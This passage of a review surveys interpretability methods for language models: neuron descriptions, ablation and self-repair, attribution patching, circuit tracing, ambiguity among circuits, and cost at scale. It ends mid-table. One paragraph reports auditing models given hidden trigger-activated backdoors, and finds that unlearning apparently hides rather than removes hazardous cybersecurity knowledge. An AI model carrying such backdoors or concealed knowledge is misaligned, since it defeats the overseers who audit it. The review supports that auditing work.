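A description of what activates a neuron can miss what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the author is John. In both cases the neuron acts through its negative pole, adding a multiple of $-w$, which makes the model more likely to produce "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

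To find out what a neuron adds, Shone and Dunlap translated its vector into words with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method. The lens measures how small changes in the residual stream at one layer affect what the model goes on to produce, then averages these effects over many positions in many texts. This gives each layer one linear map from a vector to the words it promotes.

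Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers to test whether the effect stayed the same, and found that an output has roughly the same meaning across most layers. The layers therefore largely share a code, so a name found for an output in one layer is still useful in most others.

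The 1% figure counts only neurons with several meanings at once, so the other 99% don't necessarily have a single meaning. A neuron may still activate in several unrelated contexts, or add one concept through its positive pole and another through its negative pole. This is less of a problem when explaining a particular output, since the reader knows the context and the sign, but predicting what the model will do on new text requires knowing every context in which the neuron activates.

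The J-lens also hides differences between contexts, as any averaged slope does. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some text positions contribute very noisy slopes that corrupt the average, and that fitting separate maps to different groups of activations gives better readings. Because the lens gives its readings only in words, it may reveal little about a neuron that, for example, tracks nested brackets.

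A fixed vector may not have a fixed meaning either. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but steer towards an unrelated task when added together. He searched for these vectors deliberately, so they don't show that ordinary neurons behave this way. But later layers can evidently respond to the same vector in qualitatively different ways depending on its strength, which is as much a problem for interpreting autoencoder directions as for interpreting neurons.

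A more practical test is whether the readings are useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and their J-lens words, without further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' vectors to the residual stream steered a model about as well as trained methods.

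### Do the descriptions hold on other texts?

These descriptions all come from a sample of texts, and a neuron might do something else on other texts. Shone and Dunlap mention earlier work that found that explanations of a neuron changed with the dataset. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that this matters most for safety, where researchers look inside a model to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet. A useful explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

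The post lists the kinds of text on which it would like to see Goodfire's methods tested:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated puzzle
- strings of random words
- glitch tokens, which make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

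In work by Tigges and colleagues, agents wrote new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in the corpus. This shows that the descriptions can identify new inputs that activate a neuron, but it can't rule out others, including the unexpected inputs that worry an auditor. For the same reason, an explanation of a loan decision based on samples is weaker than a proved one.

Shone and Dunlap's tests on retrained models are closer to the auditor's problem. They took models that researchers had given hidden behaviours, such as a backdoor set off by a trigger, and compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. However,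 an auditor doesn't always have the original model.

### Overlap outside the neurons

Even if most neurons are readable, superposition may still exist elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream. The argument applies to well-trained models near full capacity, because a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

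All 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. That space has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles, so most of the neurons' vectors must overlap with others. Two random directions in it typically overlap by 1/64. If 100 other neurons are active at the same strength and their vectors point in random directions, they disturb one neuron's signal by about 16%. With 4,096 active, the disturbance is as large as the signal.

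Linsefors argues that a network with this kind of overlap in its neurons as well would have too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. A method developed by Goodfire provides some empirical support. It splits a model's weights into simple subcomponents, only a few of which matter for any one input. It found fewer functioning MLP subcomponents than neurons, whereas superposition in the neurons would suggest more. This evidence depends on the method finding all the subcomponents.

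*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still describes neurons as polysemantic, an older view that some others at Anthropic have moved away from. But its main point applies even if every neuron has one clear meaning. A natural way to measure one neuron's effect on a later one is to multiply the vector the first adds to the residual stream by the weights the second uses to read from it. Because so many vectors overlap, this can give a large connection between two unrelated parts of the network. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections between learned features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Someone who read only the weights would mistake these connections for part of the model's reasoning.

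## Do findings about the parts add up to one explanation of the whole?

Even a correct description of every neuron would not explain how the neurons combine to produce an output. Researchers usually investigate this by ablating one part at a time and recording how far the output drops. In an additive model, these drops add up to the whole output. Two small functions show how the drops can fail to add up in other models. Each function has two parts, $a$ and $b$, which equal 1 when present and 0 when ablated.

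| Parts present | max(a, b) | a × b |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| One of them | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

With max(a, b), removing either part alone changes nothing, so neither seems to matter, although removing both eliminates the whole output. With a × b, removing either part eliminates the whole output, so the two effects add up to twice the total. Restoring one part at a time to a fully ablated network leads to the opposite mistakes. Each part of the maximum seems to produce the whole output, and each part of the product seems to do nothing.

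The Shapley value doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because it gives each part ½ in both. Ablating the parts together as well as separately would distinguish the cases, but $n$ parts have $2^n$ combinations. ProxySPEX could therefore test only samples of them when it looked for interactions among attention heads.

### Later layers make up for missing ones

The first evidence that language models can behave like the maximum came from GPT-2 small and a task called indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found that when they ablated heads responsible for the answer, other heads took over. They called these other heads backup heads and suspected that they resulted from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network.

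In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the layer and let the later layers react. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also deprives later layers of their input.

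Two reactions accounted for the gap. A later attention layer contributed more, which the researchers called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score, so ablating a layer there that directly adds 10 points would lower the score by only about 3. McGrath and colleagues guessed that training occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would make spare parts useful, but they had no direct evidence.

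*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also studied such compensation among attention heads. Compensation can distort rankings of parts by importance, because a backup head may seem unimportant when researchers ablate it alone and matter only once the head it backs up is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) aims to find such backups by ablating parts together.

A circuit can also matter as a whole when few of its connections matter individually. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested eight models on indirect object identification. In the median case, none of the connections in an ordinary model's circuit mattered individually. Extra training to concentrate the behaviour in fewer connections raised the share that mattered individually to 15%. Yet cutting that whole circuit reduced accuracy to 52%, compared with 98% after cutting the same number of random connections.

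### Repair or counterweight?

If a part adds 10 points to a score but ablating it lowers the score by only 3, the network may not have repaired itself. A later part may always subtract 70% of whatever the ablated part adds, so the pair contributes 10 − 7 = 3 in the intact model, and ablating the earlier part removes both amounts. Alternatively, a part that was inactive before the ablation may start adding 7. Anyone trying to remove a behaviour needs to know which is happening, because if there is an inactive backup, most of the behaviour survives until they find the backup too.

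McGrath and colleagues found evidence of both patterns. Changes in attention accounted for much of the reaction to ablations in early layers, but by layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the reaction came from MLPs subtracting less. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair is opposition that already exists in the intact model.

Such opposition is common even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the contributions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If two such contributions are equally long, the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. The pattern was absent early in training and grew as training continued. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution,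 the next layer's correction changed with it. They suggest that layers add learned features and the following layers remove those that don't fit. A learned feature found in one layer's output may therefore be gone a layer later.

This explanation can't be complete, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, where backup heads were first discovered. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve information from earlier text. The rest of the model restored 0.97 points of the correct answer's lead. Of this, 0.51 came from what the paper calls the backup response, and the rest from changes in heads that suppress copying and in the final normalisation. However, the backup response includes every other head and MLP, so an MLP that opposed the answer less would count as a backup. Some repair also occurred when rounding the weights to 4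 bits damaged the heads without switching them off, which suggests that the repair isn't just an artefact of setting activations to zero.

### Estimating ablations from slopes

Even single ablations are expensive in large models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ablated each of GPT-2's 32,491 connections in a separate run, but considered this infeasible for larger models with about a million. The usual shortcut, attribution patching, estimates every effect from one backward pass through the network:

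$$\hat\Delta_i = \nabla_{a_i} M \cdot (a_i' - a_i).$$

Here $M$ is the output score, $a_i$ is a part's activation and $a_i'$ is its replacement, often the activation on a contrasting prompt. The shortcut multiplies the change in activation by the gradient of $M$, so it has the weaknesses of any gradient explanation.

In particular, the shortcut misses backups. Take max(a, b) with $a = 1.1$ and $b = 1$. Removing $a$ lowers the output by only 0.1, because the output is then $b$. But the slope with respect to $a$ is 1, so the shortcut predicts a fall of 1.1. The error arises because the slope describes only changes too small for the backup to matter. For the product, the shortcut gets each single ablation right, but its estimates still add up to twice the output.

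*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variance in the true effects of replacing connections. As one badly overestimated connection was gradually replaced, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off. Attribution patching was still better at finding circuits than an established method that tests connections by direct replacement. Estimates can be wrong about the size of effects and still put the important connections near the top of the list.

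Attention produces the opposite error, in which the shortcut misses an important part. Suppose a head gives two tokens attention scores of 8 and 0. The softmax function, which converts scores into proportions, gives the first token 99.97% of the attention. Lowering that token's score by 10 reduces its share to 12%, but the slope at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.3 percentage points. *AtP* (2024) avoids this error by recalculating the attention proportions exactly and using slopes only for the rest of the network.

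According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), most of the shortcut's error comes from curvature, which one extra calculation can estimate. That helps where the output bends steadily, but it would do little for the saturated head. At 99.97% the curve is nearly flat and straight, so including curvature raises the predicted fall only from 0.3 to 2 points. Another option is to measure a few components directly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2. These corrections give better estimates of single ablations, but even exact single-ablation effects don't add up to the effect of ablating the parts together.

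### Making the contributions add

Researchers can also rewrite the network so that its contributions do add. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this for one prompt at a time. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reproduces a set of activations, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. Each learned feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

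$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{in}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{out}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}.$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the strengths of that layer's learned features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the others to zero.

The researchers then replaced the MLPs with these predictions and made two adjustments for the chosen prompt. They added the prediction errors back as constants, and they fixed the attention proportions and the normalisation factors at the values they had on that prompt. The rewritten model gives exactly the same output as the original. Its only remaining nonlinear steps are the thresholds, so the total input to a learned feature $t$ is a sum,

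$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

in which each term is the strength of an earlier feature or other source times a fixed weight, like a row of the loan table.

An attention head multiplies a proportion $p$ by some content $v$, so ablating either factor would remove the whole output. Fixing $p$ at 0.8 makes the output $0.8v$, which is linear in $v$, and the method attributes all of it to $v$. The joint effect no longer has to be divided between $p$ and $v$, but only because the method leaves out what determined $p$.

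The result is a graph of the steps from prompt to answer. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the test model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through learned features for producing that word's first letter in the right position.

Complete graphs are too large to read because they can have millions of connections, even for short prompts. The researchers usually remove about nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. A graph's completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from sources that the graph identifies. For another acronym, the score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for one with 55 and 0.58 for one with 27.

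### What the graphs leave out

The rewritten model matches the original exactly because it includes the errors as constants. Without those constants, and with attention running normally, the best transcoder for an 18-layer test model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard because the researchers excluded prompts where the original predicted the next token with high confidence. The average error in predicting MLP outputs was 11.5% for the test model and 21.7% for the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku.

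An error node has no inputs, so a path that reaches one stops there. In the test model, learned features and tokens provided about 80% of the input to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. The gaps can fall where an explanation is most needed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request disguised with odd spelling and capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

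They also checked whether the rewritten model responds to changes as the original does. One layer after a change, the two responses had similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

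A transcoder can also predict the right output through different steps from the original model's. For an analogy involving Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which a cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over a series of steps in the original model, the graph hides those steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrated the problem in a toy model whose true circuit was known. The transcoder replaced a computation with several successive steps with a sum of single steps, and the usual penalty for using many learned features favored this replacement.

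### Explaining where a head attends

For some prompts, the fixed attention proportions are what needs explaining. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows only that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, not why the model attended to that word.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added this information. Before the softmax, a head's attention score depends on the residual stream $x_q$ at the token doing the attending and $x_k$ at the token it may attend to. If learned features with strengths $f_i$ and $g_j$ and directions $d_i$ and $d_j$ make up these two vectors, then

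$$x_q^\top W x_k = \sum_i \sum_j f_i\, g_j\, (d_i^\top W d_j) + \text{terms with constants and errors}.$$

Every term in the double sum is an interaction between two learned features, so the method scores pairs instead of dividing each product between its factors. But the sum can be very long. With 200 active features at each token, a single attention score has 40,000 terms.

In the "Sally" example, important terms involved features on "Sally" that represent the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed these features from the score calculation in 3–10% of the heads, the model began to suggest other typical aunts' names. They think they had to change so many heads because of the Hydra effect. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

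Kamath and colleagues also used the pairs to find an unexpected way that the model judges statements. To check whether a banana is yellow, it uses some heads that attend to "banana" when the colour fits and others that attend to it when the colour doesn't, rather than recalling the fruit's colour and comparing it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Neither word alone could have explained the answer, because the heads respond to whether the two match.

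This approach explains attention scores, but the proportion of attention each token receives also depends on the scores of all the competing tokens. The approach also gives up some of the earlier simplification, because attributions through the MLPs are local slopes again. Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream because the alternatives that kept the MLP steps linear produced larger errors. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of terms by dividing the space in which a head compares tokens into a few interpretable components.

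### Two perfect circuits in one network

Suppose a method finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. Another circuit may do so too. Here is a small network that computes XOR, with four hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

Its output is $\tfrac12(h_1 + h_2) + \tfrac12(h_3 - 2h_4)$, and it answers "yes" when this exceeds ¼.

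| Inputs | Difference circuit, ½(h₁ + h₂) | Sum circuit, ½(h₃ − 2h₄) | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½, ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ |

The difference circuit checks whether one input is on without the other. The sum circuit checks whether at least one is on but not both. Each circuit alone gives the right XOR output for all four input pairs, so each passes the usual test for a circuit, although the two describe different algorithms. The situation is the same as with max(a, b), except that the parts here are whole circuits.

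Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted alternative explanations of trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons had 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly. Each circuit was consistent with about 536 different assignments of logic gates to neurons on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

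These numbers are large partly because a logic gate has only two values, while a neuron can have many. The neuron $h_3$ above has the values 0, 1 and 2 on the four XOR inputs. It can be read as an OR gate if the cutoff is between 0 and 1, or as an AND gate if the cutoff is between 1 and 2. Later neurons rule out some of these readings but not all.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but the decline stopped being significant after four gates. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation either.

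These tasks have only four basic inputs, so they leave far more undetermined than a language task would. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were again only three neurons wide.

### Different circuits, same computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on language models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so that after A B C D … A B C they should produce D. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. Circuits found with rare tokens had different connections from those found with common tokens, which might suggest that the models copy rare tokens by a separate mechanism.

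The differences had little to do with rarity. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with the same kind of token gave different circuits. The search removes connections one at a time, so when two can substitute for each other, a small difference in the data can determine which one it keeps.

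The researchers checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests correctly found separate mechanisms. Their result is therefore less troubling than the XOR counts. Two different lists of connections can describe the same computation, but the difference and sum circuits describe different computations.

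Explanations sometimes differ only in their choice of coordinates. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a change of coordinates gives another equally faithful description of the same network. For example, if a layer can be described as storing $a$ and $b$, it can also be described as storing $a + b$ and $a - b$, as long as the description of the next step is adjusted to match. Both descriptions predict the same output for every input, but they differ in what they take the layer to represent.

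### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

Many researchers test a proposed algorithm by swapping its intermediate values. An algorithm for the mango sentence might record whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then use that order to choose the answer. To test it, researchers run the model on two sentences with different orders, then take the part of the hidden state that supposedly records the order in one run and put it into the other. If the model uses this algorithm, its answer should switch to the other name.

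The order need not be stored in particular neurons, so researchers first train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the hidden state into new coordinates. One block of these coordinates is supposed to hold the variable. The map is usually linear, like a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

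They proved that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The most important assumptions are that every layer retains enough information to identify the input and that, in every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from the hidden state, compute what the algorithm would do after the swap, and choose a hidden state that produces that answer. The perfect match then results from the map's computation rather than the network's.

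In practice, an algorithm can match even a network that can't do the task. Using nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues matched the name-order algorithm to untrained Pythia models with 100% accuracy. With linear maps, accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's skill and became nearly perfect only at the end of training, which is a good reason to trust linear maps more. But the linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so even a linear map may partly learn the task.

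### Ways to narrow the choice

One reply to the theorem is to restrict the maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the swapping approach by arguing that a match counts only if the map is suitably limited and generalises to new inputs. The paper notes that researchers know of no pretrained large language model that stores such a variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Restricting the maps to linear ones therefore has some empirical support, but it would miss any variable that a large model stored nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues find the linear hypothesis intuitively appealing but say they can't justify it formally.

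Testing on new inputs relies less on such assumptions. When Sutter and colleagues tested their nonlinear maps on sentences whose names had not appeared in training, accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited sample. New inputs also distinguish the two XOR circuits. At (½, ½), the sum circuit outputs "yes", as the network does, while the difference circuit outputs "no".

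Méloux and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence, and suggest that an explanation should also justify what it leaves out. The XOR network's explanation was ambiguous because the original test was too weak, and stricter tests resolve this. Removing $h_4$ changes the network's answer to (1, 1) from "no" to "yes", but the difference circuit omits $h_4$ and so wrongly implies that removing it would change nothing. The sum circuit passes this test, but it gives only half of the full output when one input is on. If an explanation must reproduce the exact output as well as the answer, only the account that includes both circuits qualifies.

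A circuit's measured accuracy can also depend on the choice of ablation. *Circuit Condensation* replaces the signals outside a circuit with those from a contrasting prompt. Replacing the outside signals with average activations instead reduced the accuracy of circuits for completing code documentation to zero in two models, while a circuit in a third still scored 92%.

Some researchers don't think an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it, even if another does equally well. Someone looking for a connection to edit can use either of two interchangeable circuits, as long as they check for backups. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most of the results. An auditor has less freedom, because auditors often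 need to know how a model will behave on untested inputs, and two explanations that fit every test so far can lead to different predictions for those inputs.

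## Does explanation get harder as models grow?

Most experiments so far have used models with no more than a few billion parameters, while the largest current models have trillions. Making a model larger changes several things at once, and each change creates a different kind of work for anyone trying to explain the model.

| What grows | Example | Effect on explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one run | A model with 70 billion parameters does about 230 times the arithmetic of one with 0.3 billion | Query-based methods incur the price thousands of times |
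| Length of the input | From 512 tokens in BERT (2018) to a million | More input features to score, and costlier runs |
| Number of parts | From 37,000 neurons in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 1.3 million in the largest | More parts to describe |
| Parts needed on one token | From 14,000 neurons to 286,000 in the same two models | A longer account of each prediction |

Each part might also become harder to read, which is a separate matter from how many parts there are.

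### The price of querying a model

By default, LIME's standard software runs the model on 5,000 altered copies of the input. A transformer does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads. For a 500-token document and a model with 0.3 billion parameters, that makes

$$2 \times (0.3 \times 10^9) \times 500 \times 5{,}000 = 1.5 \times 10^{15}$$

operations. Suppose a graphics processor manages 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. One explanation then costs roughly the following.

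| Model | Input | Processor time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion parameters | 500 tokens | 4 seconds | 0.2 cents |
| 70 billion | 500 tokens | 15 minutes | 49 cents |
| 1 trillion, of which 50 billion active | 500 tokens | 10 minutes | 35 cents |
| 70 billion | 100,000 tokens | 94 hours | $188 |

The third model is a mixture of experts. Explaining it takes less compute than explaining the second because only the parameters that process a token add to the total.

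Forty-nine cents is a trivial amount to spend on explaining a refused mortgage. An explanation costs 5,000 times as much as the answer whatever the model's size, so the cost of explanation grows no faster than the cost of using the model. A company that explained one answer in 5,000 would roughly double its computing bill with either a small model or a large one.

Input length is a bigger problem. At 100,000 tokens, comparing each token with all the earlier ones roughly doubles the arithmetic. A linear surrogate would also have 100,000 weights, too many to fit using results from 5,000 altered copies of the input, so the user would have to score whole passages instead of words, as with SPEX.

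The estimate also assumes that each run only scores a fixed answer. Many current models first write thousands of tokens of reasoning, which may change when the input does. If a model writes 10,000 tokens before it answers, a fair test has to let it do so in each of the 5,000 runs. Testing the 500-token document then takes 21 times as many tokens, most of which the model has to generate one after another.

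Gradients take much less computation. Computing one takes about as much arithmetic as running the model three times, and integrated gradients with 100 steps takes about as much as running it 300 times. But both require access to the model's weights, which users of most commercial models don't have.

### How many neurons does a prediction need?

Methods that examine a model's internals need fewer runs, but they have more to describe when the model is larger. inneratom-ai measured how much more in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, which means every token passes through the whole network, and six were mixtures of experts. The study adapted a sparsity test from Tigges and colleagues to find the smallest share of neurons that each model could keep on a token without its loss rising by more than 2.9%.

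From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose about 20-fold. In all four dense families, the share fell and the number needed per token rose. The last column below gives each rise as a rate per doubling of parameters, using the models' nominal sizes.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per doubling |
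|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 49% |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 35% |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 18% |

No single growth rate fits these model families. The smallest Granite model needs more neurons than the largest OLMo model, so the number needed depends on more than model size.

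At five seconds per one-line neuron description, reading the explanation of one token would take about 19 hours for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 400 hours, or ten working weeks, for the largest. The next token would need a different set of neurons. Explanations may grow faster with model size than these figures suggest, because the same 2.9% rise in loss is a bigger setback for a strong model than for a weak one.

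For mixtures of experts, the number also rose from the smaller to the larger of two Granite models, mostly because the larger one has more layers. Neurons in such models may be easier to interpret than those in dense models. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, trained simple classifiers to detect a property of the text from only a few neurons. By this measure, neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, and the difference grew as the router used a smaller share of the experts.

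As inneratom-ai's clustering test suggested, much of this clarity may come from the router. This isn't necessarily a problem when explaining a single output, because the router's choice is recorded and can be part of the explanation. But the explanation then also has to cover why the router chose that expert, which isn't needed for a dense model.

### Are the parts of larger models harder to read?

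Larger networks have more neurons to explain, and each neuron would also be harder to explain if it mixed more unrelated things. But Cammarata's image classifiers stayed broadly interpretable over a 300-fold range of size, and the neurons in the larger ones have more specific descriptions.

But all those networks learned to classify the same images, while a larger language model also learns facts and skills that a smaller one lacks. Cammarata reports similar results for language models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and little difference between dense models and mixtures of experts. About 97% of neurons in the sets he examined most closely were not arbitrary mixtures, but he describes these samples as relatively small. His colleagues' published sparsity figures come from one model with 35 billion parameters, so there is much less evidence for the claim about the largest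 language models than for the claim about image networks.

The number of neurons in a model can overstate the work of explaining it, at least in early layers, because some neurons need no description and others need only a simple one. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) examined the OPT family, which ranges from 125 million to 66 billion parameters and uses ReLU neurons, whose output can be exactly zero. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Many of the others detected particular tokens or short token sequences.

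Sparse autoencoders scale less well. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained one with 34 million features on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*). Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, a much shorter list than the roughly 4,600 neurons per layer that the largest Gemma 3 model needs. But the list was incomplete. The model could name every London borough, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts need larger autoencoders, and about two-thirds of this one's features never activated in the researchers' sample.

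That same year, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations (*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*). When its reconstruction replaced those activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute, which agrees with the upper end of Bushnaq's estimate. Bushnaq adds that tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which may make the model's predictions even worse. He also warns that an autoencoder could miss half or even nine-tenths of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit.

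Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders also had nearly twice as much error in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in the small test model, but the models differ in more than size, so this is at most weak evidence that larger models are harder to explain.

### Circuits in a 70-billion-parameter model

In an early test of whether circuit analysis works on a large model, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, 2023). They examined how the model produces the letter of the correct option in a multiple-choice question once it has determined which answer is correct.

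The standard methods, including attribution to the output and replacing activations from one prompt with those from another, worked much as they had in small models. With them, the researchers found a small set of attention heads and MLPs that determine the answer letter. They then tried to explain some of the heads that attend to the correct letter. On ordinary questions, these heads seemed to use a learned feature for an item's place in a list, such as "third item". When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did.

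Researchers found the relevant parts despite the model's size, but their explanation failed on inputs slightly different from the ones they had based it on. One of the two XOR circuits failed in the same way, in a network with four hidden neurons.

### Explanations of inputs across model sizes

The length of an input attribution doesn't depend on the model's size, but the attribution may become less faithful as the model grows. In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) compared four versions of the language model DeBERTaV3, with 22 million to 304 million parameters. They explained only 100 examples from each dataset because LIME required so much computation.

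They measured faithfulness by removing the words LIME ranked highest and recording how far the probability of the model's answer fell. They also measured how much the words LIME selected overlapped with words people had highlighted as important. MNLI and e-SNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another, and CoS-e contains commonsense questions.

| Dataset | Fall in probability: smallest / largest model | Overlap with people: smallest / largest model |
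|---|---|---|
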